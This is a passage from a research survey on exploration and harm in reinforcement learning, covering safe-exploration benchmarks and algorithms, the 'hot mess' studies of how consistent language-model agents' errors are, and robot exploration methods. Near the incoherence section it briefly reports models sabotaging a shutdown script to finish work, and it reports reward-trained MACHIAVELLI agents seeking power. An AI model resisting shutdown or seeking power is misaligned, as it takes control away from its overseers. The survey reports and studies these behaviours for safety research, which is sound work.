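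These two agents did worse than coin tossing because they had learned to avoid a small penalty for moving right, which kept them away from a reward they had never seen. A successful episode earns 0.99 points instead of 1 because each of its ten moves to the right carries a penalty of 0.001. Judging by the total penalties, A2C moved right on about 9% of its steps and DQN on about 21%.

*Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization* (2023) measured how far several methods get on deep sea within 100,000 episodes:

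| Method | Greatest depth solved |
|---|---|
| Plain actor-critic, with no exploration bonus | about 14 |
| Actor-critic with a fixed bonus for uncertainty | about 50 |
| Bootstrapped DQN | about 50 |
| ERSAC, which adjusts the size of the bonus as it learns | at least 100 |

The plain agent's learning time grew exponentially with depth, as expected from the theory, while ERSAC's grew roughly with the square of the depth. With a million episodes, ERSAC reached the goal at depth 250 in 99 of 100 runs. In their 2017 paper on deep exploration, Osband and colleagues calculate that a planner that knew the grid, but not which action moves right in each square, would need (N + 1)/2 episodes on average, or about 25 at N = 50. Coin tossing would need about 10^15 episodes.

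Coherent methods can fail too. *Provable and Practical* (2023) tested chains of 25 to 100 states with 20 runs each, and Bootstrapped DQN's scores dropped quickly as the chains grew. Part of the drop may come from the experiment's design, since every agent had 100,000 steps in total, enough for about 2,900 episodes on the shortest chain but only about 900 on the longest.

Another cause is that Bootstrapped DQN's estimates can become too similar. If they are all trained on episodes without rewards, they may all end up giving unvisited places a value of zero. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) countered this by adding a different fixed random function to each estimate, and only that version scaled to large chain problems. Vashishtha (2026), in *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution*, gets a similar effect from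 a single network by mixing invented observations into the agent's data. This agent solved deep sea up to N = 50, and its learning time grew as N^1.45. Doubling the depth from 25 to 50 therefore multiplied its learning time by about 2.7, whereas the same change would multiply the learning time of coin tossing by about 34 million.

### A lock with misleading rewards

Henaff (2019), in *Explicit Explore-Exploit Algorithms in Continuous State Spaces*, used a harder version of the combination lock. Each level has two good states and a dead state that the agent can't leave until the episode ends. Two of the four actions lead to the dead state and the other two to the good states on the next level. With probability 0.1, the two good actions swap their effects, so the agent has to watch where it lands instead of memorising a sequence. As in the simpler lock, random actions reach the end of 20 levels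 about once in a million attempts.

Henaff's algorithm, Neural-E³, trains several neural networks to predict what each action will do. It then looks for actions on which the networks disagree, because trying one will show that at least one network is wrong. At 20 levels, it explored for 1,500 episodes before pursuing rewards.

In the first version of the task, the only reward was 5 points at the end. Neural-E³ and DQN both found it in most runs, though DQN usually needed more episodes. DQN did best when it stopped taking random actions almost immediately. Henaff suggests that the untrained network may have overestimated the value of unfamiliar actions, so the agent explored simply by choosing the actions it rated highest. DQN's success also depended on the implementation, since the same algorithm did very poorly in another programmer's version.

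The second version gave the agent 0.1 points for entering a dead state and deducted 1/H points for each step into a good one, where H is the number of levels. An agent that survived to the end lost about 1 point but collected 5. On the longer locks, only Neural-E³ learned to survive to the end. DQN, PPO and a version of PPO with a novelty bonus learned to enter the dead states instead. Neural-E³ received less reward than the others while it was exploring.

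To isolate the effect of exploration, Henaff also built a version of Neural-E³ that learned the same kind of model from uniformly random actions. The two versions did about equally well in 5-by-5 mazes, but the original's advantage grew with the size of the maze.

This does not make Neural-E³ safe. Its exploration score measures only disagreement between predictions, so it gives a dead state the same score as a good one if their outcomes are equally uncertain. In Henaff's lock, an agent that enters a dead state loses the rest of that episode.

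### Montezuma's Revenge

The best-known failure of random exploration is on the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. To score its first points, the player must climb down ladders, jump across a gap, avoid a rolling skull and pick up a key. Most mistakes are fatal. The original DQN agent, which explored with ε-greedy, scored zero. Plappert and colleagues compared parameter noise with ε-greedy on 21 Atari games and found it often better, especially in games that require consistent behaviour, but it also could not explore *Montezuma's Revenge* sufficiently.

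Most Atari games are easier because they give small rewards along the way that guide the agent. In the 49 games that Osband and colleagues tested, Bootstrapped DQN reached human-level scores about 30% faster than DQN, but the two methods' best scores were about the same. They note that random exploration would be hopeless if a game gave a small reward for dying. Henaff later built something close to this.

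Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) solved the exploration problem with *Go-Explore*, which averaged more than 43,000 points, almost four times the previous record. With some hand-written knowledge about the game, it averaged more than 650,000. The program keeps an archive of situations it has reached. It picks one, returns to it, and explores from there with random actions, usually repeating the previous action. It adds any new situation to the archive. A second stage then trains a policy that can play the game reliably from the start.

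*Go-Explore* still explores with random actions, but they only have to find the next short stretch because the program can return to its best position after every mistake. The 2019 version returned by restoring a saved state of the game. A later version learned to travel back to a chosen situation, but it still needed a reset after each death, which isn't possible in a real house.

### Counting harm

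The experiments so far measure whether an agent finds rewards. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduces Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks that also measures harm and records it separately from rewards. A robot has to reach a place, press a button or push a box while avoiding hazards such as fragile vases and moving objects.

Ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms, which ignored the costs, earned high rewards by taking unsafe actions. The constrained algorithms tried to keep the cost of each episode below a limit. One approach raises the penalty for unsafe behaviour when the cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below. These agents stayed near the limit by the end of training but earned less reward. The penalty rises only after the agent exceeds the limit, so it cannot prevent the first violations.

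Safety Gym mainly compares agents that all pursue the same task. It shows that an agent can do a task well and still cause a lot of damage, but not whether acting at random would have been worse. SafeLife, by Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), has a similar limitation. Its world follows the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow, move and die. Its side-effect score compares the final pattern with the one that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. Agents trained only for reward performed well and tended to cause large side effects, which suggests that an agent can do considerable harm without aiming to.

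*Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* (Pan, Chan and colleagues, 2023) introduced the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, a set of 134 text adventures in which the player chooses among written options. A language model labelled the scenes for harm, deception, attempts to gain power and other behaviour. The benchmark scores harm relative to an agent that chooses at random. An agent trained to maximise the game's points behaved less ethically and sought more power than the random agent. Agents built on GPT-4 did less harm than the random agent when instructed to behave morally.

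This supports part of the third claim, since pursuing a goal increased the harm. But the games' writers chose the goals, and they may have rewarded ruthless characters because they make better stories. A goal drawn at random might not have had the same effect. The GPT-4 result also shows that a competent agent can do less harm than one acting at random if it has been told what to avoid.

In these games, a single choice can stand for a whole plan, such as poisoning a rival, that would take a physical agent many correct steps. A random player can therefore do multi-step harm by picking one line from a list, whereas the random actor in the hub example almost never completed the sequence that led to the flood. If MACHIAVELLI required the player to carry out each plan in detail, the gap between reward-seeking and random agents would probably be wider.

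In cliff walking, by contrast, once the Q-learning agent has learned its route, it falls only when it takes a random action. The experiments therefore fit the distinction between single-step and multi-step harm, but none tests it by giving agents randomly drawn goals and counting both kinds of harm in the same environment.

### Staying within a safety budget

Two algorithms published in 2026 are designed to prevent excessive harm starting with the first episode of learning, and both need prior knowledge. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, which begins with a policy that is safe but performs poorly. This policy might come from a simulator or recorded data, and it takes over when the learning agent gets close to a safety limit.

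Suppose the cleaning robot is allowed up to 10 points of damage per episode and has already caused 4. Before each action, SOOPER estimates how much more damage would follow if the robot took that action and then handed control to the cautious policy, and it adds a penalty for uncertainty. The robot may go ahead if the result is 5 points, which brings the total to 9, but the cautious policy takes over if the result is 7, which would bring the total to 11.

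The robot does its riskier experiments inside a learned model of the world. An imagined episode stops whenever the cautious policy would take over, and the robot receives a low estimate of the reward that policy would get from then on. It therefore learns to avoid handovers when it can safely get more reward on its own. A bonus for uncertainty encourages it to visit places where new data would improve the model, and as the model improves, the robot can act alone more often.

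Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected damage stays within the budget in every episode. The proof assumes that the cautious policy is safe and that the true values lie within the model's error margins. It also assumes a known limit on how much a small change in the robot's situation or action can alter the outcome. This last assumption is easier to justify for driving across a flat floor than at the top of a staircase, where a difference of one centimetre can determine whether the robot falls.

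In five simulated tasks, the agent had to adapt a policy trained under slightly different physics. SOOPER stayed within the safety budget throughout training in all five, and it matched or outperformed every competing algorithm that also stayed within the budget. It also worked from camera-like images in a task where it had to swing up a pole on a moving cart. Wendl and colleagues then trained a remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres, with 60 control decisions per second. Over five runs, the car met the safety limit throughout and ended up earning about twice as much reward as the cautious policy.

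In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) handle uncertainty differently, with an algorithm called SBSRL that draws many possible models of how the world might respond. It accepts a policy only if, in every model, the expected damage stays below the limit minus a safety margin. The agent must also choose a policy from which it will learn enough, measured by how uncertain the model is along the route. If the most rewarding safe policy already meets this requirement, the agent explores no further. Exploration ends once the agent would not learn enough from any safe policy.

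For this to work, at least one of the sampled models must be close to the truth. If each is close enough with probability p, the agent needs about ln(1/δ)/p samples to reduce the chance of failure to δ. But the lower bound on p shrinks exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the state. If a sample has an even chance of being close enough in each quantity and δ is 5%, the agent needs 47 samples for a state with four quantities and about 10^14 for one with 45. The safety margin also grows with the square of the horizon, unless the samples come closer to the truth. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the required number of samples can be large, but report that far fewer are enough in practice.

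They tested the version covered by their proof on two small tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart. SBSRL stayed within the limit in every episode and came close to the best possible reward. An otherwise similar agent that relied on the average prediction broke the limit in both tasks. The jammed door was dangerous for a robot that planned with averages for the same reason.

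Vignola and colleagues also tested SBSRL on a simulated race car. The agent saw the car's five most recent measurements, 45 numbers in total. They replaced the statistical model in the proof with a small set of neural networks, so the formal guarantee no longer applied. They measured harm by the kinetic energy the car lost in collisions. Over three runs, SBSRL improved on the initial policy and kept this loss within the limit, while a version that used only the average estimate lost more energy.

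These results show that safe learning is possible beyond tiny grids, given a good starting policy or data. They provide less evidence about how the difficulty grows. The tasks range from a pendulum to images and a fast car, but neither paper's main experiments add hazards or dimensions one at a time while keeping the rest of the task the same. The safety limit applies to average accumulated damage, so a policy can satisfy it and still occasionally have a serious accident. Both algorithms learn in episodes, and someone has to put the car back at the start after each one.

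### Hazards missing from the simulator

With ordinary action noise, one agent that Plappert and colleagues trained, a simulated two-legged runner called HalfCheetah, learned to flip onto its back and wiggle forwards. In the simulator, this only meant a lower score than it could have earned by running. A physical robot that moved this way might crack its casing or burn out a motor. If a simulator does not model such damage, the agent has no reason to avoid it and the experimenter cannot measure it.

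The same problem affects experiments that do measure safety. Zero violations means only that the agent avoided the hazards on the designers' list. If the cost function for a race car covers only collisions with tyres, it doesn't penalize driving over a cable, so it gives neither SOOPER nor SBSRL an incentive to slow down for one. SOOPER's cautious policy doesn't help if it was trained to avoid only the hazards on the same list.

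## Tests of language models: are failures on long tasks random or consistent?

A language model working as an agent runs commands, edits files and calls other programs, sometimes for hundreds of steps. Researchers can give it the same long task many times and compare the failures. Failures that differ from run to run resemble random actions, while failures that repeat look more like the pursuit of a wrong goal.

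Errors differ from exploration because an exploring agent acts in order to learn, while a model that gets a question wrong was trying to answer it. In the tests below, the model also learns nothing from one attempt to the next. The two are still related, because the random sampling that lets a language model explore during reinforcement learning is also one reason why two attempts at the same task can end differently in ordinary use.

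### The hot mess hypothesis

The machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed in a blog post that the more intelligent an agent is, the less coherent its behaviour tends to be. He called this the "hot mess" theory. People, for example, are clever but often undermine their own aims. Many arguments about dangerous AI rest on the opposite assumption, that a very capable system will pursue one goal consistently.

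Sohl-Dickstein tested the idea with a small survey of fellow scientists. Some of them listed 60 machine learning models, organisms, people and institutions. Five others ranked the list by intelligence, and six ranked it by coherence, meaning how well a single fixed goal would explain each one's behaviour. Among living creatures, among organisations and among machine learning models, the smarter ones were ranked as less coherent. Sohl-Dickstein calls this a pilot study. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence. A clever agent may also look incoherent only because people don't understand its plans.

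Sohl-Dickstein also points out that a less coherent agent may still be more effective, because an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it uses coherently. An agent with a capability of 100 that uses 20% of it coherently would have an effective capability of 20, while one with a capability of 10 that uses 80% coherently would have only 8. In *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Jakub suggests asking how much influence a system has on its surroundings instead of how coherent it is.

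### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), including Sohl-Dickstein, measured models' errors in *The Hot Mess of AI* instead of collecting opinions as the survey did. They divide a model's error into two parts. *Bias* is the error of the model's average answer, and *variance* is the spread of individual attempts around that average. Total error is bias² + variance, and *error-incoherence* is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

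Suppose a coding agent writes the same program ten times, and three tests check each version. If a test has a pass rate of p, its bias² is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p). These add up to 1 − p, the test's failure rate.

| Test | Pass rate | Error | Bias² | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| C | 0% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | 1.5 | 1.25 | 0.25 |

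The error-incoherence is 0.25/1.5, or 17%. A new attempt would be expected to fix the same fraction of failures. Of the 15 failures, ten are on test C, which the agent never passes, and five are on test B, which it passes half the time.

If the agent then learns to pass test C every time, it fails 5 times instead of 15. Its results on test B are as variable as before, but its error-incoherence rises from 17% to 50%. A rise in error-incoherence therefore doesn't show that an agent has become more erratic.

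For multiple-choice questions, the main measure uses the probabilities the model gives to the options. Suppose a question has two options, and the model gives the right one a probability of 90% on one attempt and 10% on another. The geometric mean of the two attempts, rescaled so that the options add up to 100%, gives each option 50%. The bias term is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. The total error is the average of −ln 0.9 and −ln 0.1, or 1.20. The variance is the remaining 0.51, which is 42% of the total error, so error-incoherence is 42%.

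### Longer attempts, more scattered errors

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters in summer 2025. All of these models write out their reasoning before answering. The tasks included difficult science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), and questions about the model's own attitudes, such as whether it would accept being disconnected. The models also had to fix reported bugs in real software in SWE-bench, a set of 500 programming tasks, with a limit of 250 messages and one hour per task.

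Each model attempted each question at least 30 times. For GPQA and MMLU, this meant three attempts with each of ten sets of example questions in the prompt, so part of the variance came from changing the examples.

The team then grouped the questions by how long the model reasoned on average, or by how many actions it took. Error-incoherence rose with length for every model and kind of task. On GPQA, it rose almost identically for all sizes of Qwen3, even though the larger models got more answers right. On SWE-bench, o3-mini had the lowest error-incoherence on short tasks but the steepest rise, while o4-mini's started higher and rose less.

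Some of the questions about attitudes were open-ended and had no correct answer, so the team could not measure bias. Instead, it converted the answers into vectors and measured how far apart they were. The spread generally grew as the reasoning got longer, though differences in wording may account for part of it.

Models reason longer on harder questions, so the trend could come from the difficulty of the questions rather than the length of the reasoning. To separate the two, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half had clearly higher error-incoherence, although accuracy was about the same in both. Since both halves contain the same questions, differences in difficulty between questions cannot explain the gap.

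The split still doesn't show that longer reasoning causes scattered errors. A long argument can reach more different answers than a short one, and an attempt that has gone wrong may take longer to finish. When the team used a setting that lets models reason for longer, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Unusually long reasoning may therefore be more a sign that an attempt has gone wrong than the cause.

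*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) tested the effect of length more directly by giving two open reasoning models tasks of different lengths that began with the same steps. When the task had twice as many steps, average accuracy on the shared first steps fell in all four experiments. Longer lists in the prompt accounted for the largest part of the drop, about half in one model. The experiments measured accuracy, so they don't show whether the additional errors were random or consistent.

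### Larger models

To study the effect of model size, Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. Error-incoherence fell with model size on the easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, where the results were noisy. The Gemma 3 family showed a similar rise on the hardest MMLU questions, but Llama 3 did not.

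Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, argue that the measure can produce this rise. Each attempt in these tests gave a single letter as its answer, and the geometric mean of such answers puts nearly all the probability on the most common one. If that answer is correct, the bias is close to zero and almost all the error counts as variance. A model that answers correctly eight times out of nine therefore gets an error-incoherence of 1, while a model that gives the same wrong answer eight times and the correct answer once gets 0.125.

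Over a whole set of questions, the measure is roughly the number of attempts that differ from the model's most common answer, divided by the number of wrong attempts. When a larger model correctly answers questions that a smaller one always got wrong, the number of wrong attempts falls without a drop in the number of differing attempts, so the measure rises. The same thing happened when the coding agent learned to pass test C.

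Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures, such as how often two attempts at the same question disagree, to the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions. In all three model families, all four measures fell from the smallest model to the largest. By these measures, the larger models were more consistent, even where their error-incoherence was higher.

The trend with length is harder to dismiss on these grounds. Hägele and colleagues found that error-incoherence rose on questions with longer reasoning, even though accuracy fell on those questions and lower accuracy by itself should reduce error-incoherence.

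Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models grew from 47,000 to 5 million parameters, bias fell faster than variance. They conclude that the models learned the right target faster than they learned to pursue it reliably. A LessWrong post, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that the small models missed the target because they could not reach it, not because they had a different aim. The models always chose the most likely next symbol, so the variation came from different starting points rather than random choices.

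### What "incoherence" leaves out

The same post objects that error-incoherence does not measure the size of the error. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 has an error-incoherence close to 1, but this does not show that the model is harmless. A broken model that always gives the same wrong answer has an error-incoherence of 0.

One of the paper's authors replied in the comments that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name. The author acknowledged that the team had not studied how few errors models make, or whether errors within a single attempt are related. The author also conceded that some of the writing overstated what the results mean for AI safety, especially for superintelligence.

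Hägele and colleagues then revised their summary to describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent, and to call the trend with length their most robust finding. They still see the results as evidence that future failures may look more like "industrial accidents" than like the coherent pursuit of goals nobody trained for. In their defence, they argued that because AI companies work to reduce total error, not to change the mix of bias and variance, it is still worth asking what the remaining errors look like.

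Error-incoherence can also be misleading about an agent's actions, because it compares only the results of different attempts. Suppose the task in the example with the ten-step lock and the hub with nine exits is to reach one particular exit. An agent that acts at random ends up in the dead end 99.9% of the time, so its error-incoherence, calculated with squared errors, is only 0.1%. An agent that competently pursues a new random goal on each attempt, drawn from all ten end states, fails in many different ways and has an error-incoherence of 50%.

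Scattered results can have several other causes. An agent may lose track of an instruction it read thousands of words earlier, or fail to look up a fact it needed. Repeating the instruction just before the critical step might prevent the first mistake but not the second. Graham and colleagues add that even a perfectly coherent model may vary its answers if a question is ambiguous or it has no preference between the options. They cite an experiment in which models often sabotaged a shutdown script to finish their work. A later study found that most of this behaviour disappeared when the prompt made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority.

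### Newer models and longer tasks

The models in the original study are now more than a year old. Graham and colleagues tested newer ones, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.4, on 175 short questions chosen to avoid ambiguity and indifference. They asked each question 20 times, and another language model sorted the answers into incompatible positions. Depending on the model, all 20 answers were compatible on 71% to 94% of the questions. Models fine-tuned on narrow data, such as insecure computer code, contradicted themselves far more often. These were single questions, so the results may not apply to long tasks.

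*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) covers longer tasks. It analyses data from METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, on 26 AI systems and 228 software tasks. The newest system dates from spring 2026, and the longest tasks take a person about 30 hours. In 83% of cases, repeated attempts by the same system at the same task either all succeeded or all failed. If the length of a task alone determined the chance of success, and attempts were otherwise independent, the figure would be about 60%.

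Suppose a system succeeds in half of its attempts at one-hour tasks. If each attempt is a coin toss, six attempts at the same task will all succeed or all fail only 3% of the time. If the system can always do half of the tasks and never the other half, this will happen every time. The METR data suggest that real tasks are closer to the second case than their length alone would imply. But these results don't show that an agent repeated the same mistake, because it can fail a task in a different way each time.

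*Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026), by contrast, found that most errors varied from one attempt to the next. Two agents each tried three times to convert eight sets of brain data into a usable form, and graders assessed 206 parts of the work separately. A few parts were hard every time. These results are compatible with METR's if many of METR's tasks are either well within a system's abilities or far beyond them, while much of the data conversion was near the agents' limits.

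Two other studies looked at what happens during a failed attempt. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) compares how 11 families of models use software tools with the approach that successful attempts usually take. A model consistently took a wrong path on tasks it always failed, but on tasks it sometimes failed, it drifted gradually from the usual approach, and no single early mistake explained the failure. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) instead emphasises the first mistake, which was a reasoning or planning error in 46% of failed attempts. When a mistake caused no visible error, agents noticed it only about one time in seven, and an uncorrected mistake affected the rest of the attempt.

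A failure can therefore be random at the start and consistent afterwards. If an agent misreads which folder to clean up, it may spend the next hundred steps competently deleting the wrong files. Another attempt might begin with a different misreading, so the results would look random across attempts even though each attempt followed a plan.

The METR data also can't easily show whether agents become more or less error-prone as a task goes on. Success rates drop more slowly with task length than they would if the risk of failure per step were constant. Some analysts have concluded that the risk falls during a task, but Zhao shows that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose half of the tasks have a constant 1% risk of failure per step and the other half a constant 10%. The average risk among tasks the agent hasn't yet failed is 5.5% at the first step but only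 2.2% after 20 steps, because the agent has already failed most of the hard tasks.

### From the share of errors to the amount of harm

The number of scattered failures can fall even as their share of all failures grows. Suppose a model fails in 200 of 1,000 runs, and 40% of those failures are scattered. That makes 80 scattered failures and 120 consistent ones. If a better model fails in 50 of 1,000 runs and 80% of those failures are scattered, it has 40 scattered failures and 10 consistent ones. But if people trust the better model enough to run it 10,000 times, it will have 400 scattered failures and 100 consistent ones.

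The harm also depends on what the agent can access and whether anyone can undo its actions. When a task can be restarted, averaging several attempts removes much of the variance. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging E attempts by o4-mini on GPQA divided the variance by about E. If half of the error is variance, averaging 32 attempts removes about 48% of the total error. They note that this is impractical for agents acting in the world, which usually can't return to the starting point. For example, an agent that deletes a database can't restore it by trying the task again.

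In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. They measure harm separately from consistency. They calculate risk as the probability that an agent breaks a rule, such as one against destructive operations, multiplied by the average severity of the violation. Their safety score is 1 minus this risk. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe 1% of the time would still score 0.99, so they leave safety out of their overall average and treat any decline in it as a separate warning.

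Sohl-Dickstein argues that incoherent failures are less likely to be a surprise, because they should be visible throughout development. This holds for common failures but not for rare ones. If an agent makes a particular destructive mistake in 1% of its attempts at a task, 30 test attempts have a 74% chance of missing it. A mistake that the agent makes every time it encounters a certain situation shows up in the first test that includes that situation.

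## Robots, cooling plants and recommender systems: exploration outside simulators

Random exploration can damage a machine even when every command stays within the machine's limits, as Raffin, Kober and Stulp found in *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They worked with the neck of a humanoid robot called David, a flexible column that four tendons bend and twist. The agent had five seconds to bring the neck to a target pose. It changed the force on each tendon 30 times a second, by at most 5 newtons each time. A safety limit kept every force between 10 and 40 newtons.

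They first tried the standard method, which adds a new random number to every command. They had to stop the run early because the rapidly changing commands were damaging the tendons, which would have broken from friction against their bearings.

With steps of up to 5 newtons, a force can cross its whole permitted range in a fifth of a second. No single change breaks anything, but the agent sends 108,000 commands an hour, and the tendons rub a little more each time the force reverses. This wear requires many actions but no particular sequence, so it is neither single-step nor multi-step harm as defined earlier. A limit on the size of each action therefore doesn't rule it out.

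The random commands that cause this damage also produce little useful information. A robot's body responds too slowly to follow rapid commands, so a push one way and a push back largely cancel before the robot has moved far. The square-root law of random walks applies here too, and the effect gets worse as the robot receives more commands per second. Simulated motors usually don't wear out, which may be why researchers who worked mainly in simulation gave the problem little attention.

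### Holding the noise steady

Raffin and colleagues propose a remedy called generalised state-dependent exploration, or gSDE. The program draws a random function that converts the robot's current situation into a perturbation, and keeps that function for n steps instead of drawing a new random number at every step. Within those steps, the same situation always produces the same perturbation, and the perturbation changes gradually as the neck's posture does. Setting n to 1 gives ordinary noise, and setting it to the length of the episode gives an older method that explores too little when episodes are long.

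In four simulated walking tasks, redrawing the function every eight steps reduced the mean squared change between commands by 15% to 33% compared with ordinary noise. Average scores rose in three tasks and fell by about 5% in the fourth.

On the neck itself, an agent using gSDE trained for two hours without the trouble that had ended the first run. In a test movement, its average errors were 2.65 millimetres and 2.85 degrees. Another agent, trained for the same time with ordinary noise and a filter that removed rapid changes, was about as accurate, but its movements were nearly twice as jittery. The neck's existing controller, which engineers had built using a physical model, was smoother than either agent and had half the position error of the gSDE agent. The trial shows that learning on this hardware is possible, but not that it beats conventional engineering.

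Raffin and colleagues also used gSDE to teach a four-legged robot to walk and a remote-controlled car to drive around a track. The walking robot practiced for about eight hours over several days, and the car for less than half an hour. They report no success rates for either robot. People and equipment handled the resets that a simulator does automatically. A treadmill helped return the walking robot to its starting position, and a safety driver took over when the car was about to crash.

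### Smoother movements reach further

*Fade to...Red?* (López and Cruz, 2026) compares random perturbations by "colour", which describes how much of the variation is slow. The noise's power at frequency f is proportional to 1/f^β. White noise has β = 0, so fast and slow variations are equally strong. Pink noise has β = 1. Red noise has β = 2, so halving the frequency quadruples the power, and the perturbation drifts slowly in one direction before it turns.

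Noise alone drove a simulated Fetch robot arm for 100 episodes of 50 steps. The gripper's greatest distance from its starting point averaged 24.5 centimetres with white noise, 47.0 with pink and 61.4 with red. The jerkiness of the commands fell from 2.35 with white noise to 0.12 with red.

The measure of jerk is the average square of a_t − 2a_(t−1) + a_(t−2), where a_t is the command at step t. If the three commands are independent with variance v, this average is v + 4v + v = 6v. The software squeezes the random numbers into the arm's permitted range, which leaves a variance of about 0.39, so white noise should give a jerk of about 2.4, which matches the measured value. With red noise, neighbouring commands are nearly equal, so the three terms almost cancel.

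An arm that reaches 2.5 times as far can find distant objects more easily, but it can also hit more things. A sphere with a radius of 61.4 centimetres has nearly 16 times the volume of one with a radius of 24.5 centimetres. A smoothly moving arm may hit a glass that a jittering arm would not reach. López and Cruz also warn that strongly correlated noise can drive a robot into the boundaries of its workspace. Smoothing therefore protects the motors but puts more of the surroundings at risk, a small example of the trade-off between random and coherent exploration.

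Learning improved less than the difference in reach might suggest. Over 6,000 training runs on four simulated tasks, red noise caused about a third as much jerk as white noise, but it clearly sped up learning only on the task of moving the gripper to a target. No colour produced significantly better final performance, and on a task that required picking up a block, the robot learned more slowly with 15 of the 48 alternatives to white noise. One possible reason is that slow noise can hold the gripper open or shut for too long, so the robot seldom discovers how to grasp.

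The colour of the noise used late in training had no measurable effect on learning, but ending with red instead of white noise cut jerk by 40% to 50%. A designer could therefore use red noise at that stage to reduce wear. gSDE learned least efficiently of all the methods, although López and Cruz tested it only with a new random function for each episode. They calculated jerk from the commands and used no physical robot, so the reduction in wear remains a prediction.

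### Small adjustments to a trained policy

Even with gentler noise, a long correct sequence of movements is still hard to find by chance. Several robot systems published in 2026 avoid that search by starting from a *vision-language-action model*, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The model has learned from recorded human demonstrations and can usually get close to the goal. Reinforcement learning then improves the robot's performance on the part of the task where errors of a millimetre matter.

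Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026), in *RL Token*, use this approach at the company Physical Intelligence. They freeze the large model and compress its internal features into a short summary, the "RL token", which becomes the input to a much smaller learning agent. The large model generates the next ten commands, and the small agent may edit them. They train the agent to maximise expected reward minus a penalty proportional to the squared distance between its commands and the large model's commands, so it explores close to movements that already make sense.

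Choosing ten commands at a time also shortens the horizon. The difficult part of each task takes 250 to 1,000 commands, or 25 to 100 decisions. People shorten the horizon further by starting many practice episodes just before the difficult part, for example with the robot already holding both ends of a zip tie.

After 15 minutes to five hours of robot data per task, the agents learned to drive screws, fasten zip ties and plug in chargers and Ethernet cables more quickly or reliably. Success on the screw task rose from 20% to 65%, and the hardest phases ran up to three times as fast. Xu and colleagues removed parts of the method in separate tests and found that the penalty for departing from the large model's proposal mattered most. When the small agent no longer received the proposal as input, it drifted early in training and failed more often before eventually catching up.

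Staying close to known movements still let the robot discover some new ones. When an Ethernet plug did not go in on the first try, the trained robot pressed and wiggled it, which the human demonstrators had not done. Half of its insertions were faster than every demonstration.

*BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) makes more use of human corrections. An operator watches the robot and takes over when it is about to fail in a way it can't recover from. A separate network learns how people would correct each proposed movement and how consistent those corrections are for each joint. The agent must stay close to the predicted correction wherever people agree. When a robot plugged in a phone charger, the spread of the corrections was about three times as large on the least consistent joint as on the most consistent one. The method divides each squared deviation by the variance of the corrections,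 so the same deviation counts about nine times as much on the most consistent joint as on the least.

Each of the three physical tasks had a limit of 90 episodes on the robot, including about 20 that the team recorded beforehand as corrections. The table gives success rates over 60 test trials per task and the share of control steps that a person took over during training.

| Task | Success before | Success after | Human control during training |
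|---|---|---|---|
| Plugging in a phone charger | 90% | 100% | 12.2% |
| Hanging up a snack packet | 0% | 85% | 17.0% |
| Aligning a cloth | 36.7% | 90% | 65.3% |

The charger and cloth results cover only the precise final phase. Across all four tasks, including one in simulation, the average success rate rose from 38.8% to 91.2%. Zhao and colleagues also ran their own version of RL Token with the same amount of data. On the charger task, it succeeded 58.3% of the time, compared with 90% for the model it started from. It reached 96.7% with about three times as much data, which suggests that practice can make a competent robot worse before improving it.

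Two methods that trained a policy from scratch, without a vision-language-action model, never succeeded within this budget on either task the team tested them on. The operator had to control the robot more than 90% of the time. The theory of sparse rewards would predict this, since each task takes about a minute and some give a reward only at the end.

These intervention rates don't measure how often the robot would have caused damage if nobody had been watching, because an operator may step in to prevent a collision or just to save a failed attempt. The operator also has to notice the problem in time, whereas in the theoretical guarantees with mentors, the agent recognises when to ask for help.

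### Practising inside a learned model

Another way to protect the hardware is to explore inside a learned *world model*, as SOOPER does. In *SafeDojo* (2026), the model generates short videos of the imagined future. For each starting situation, the policy proposes 16 sequences of movements. One network scores how well each imagined attempt performs the task, and another predicts whether the arm will touch an obstacle. Training raises and lowers the penalty for predicted contact, as some of the constrained algorithms in Safety Gym do.

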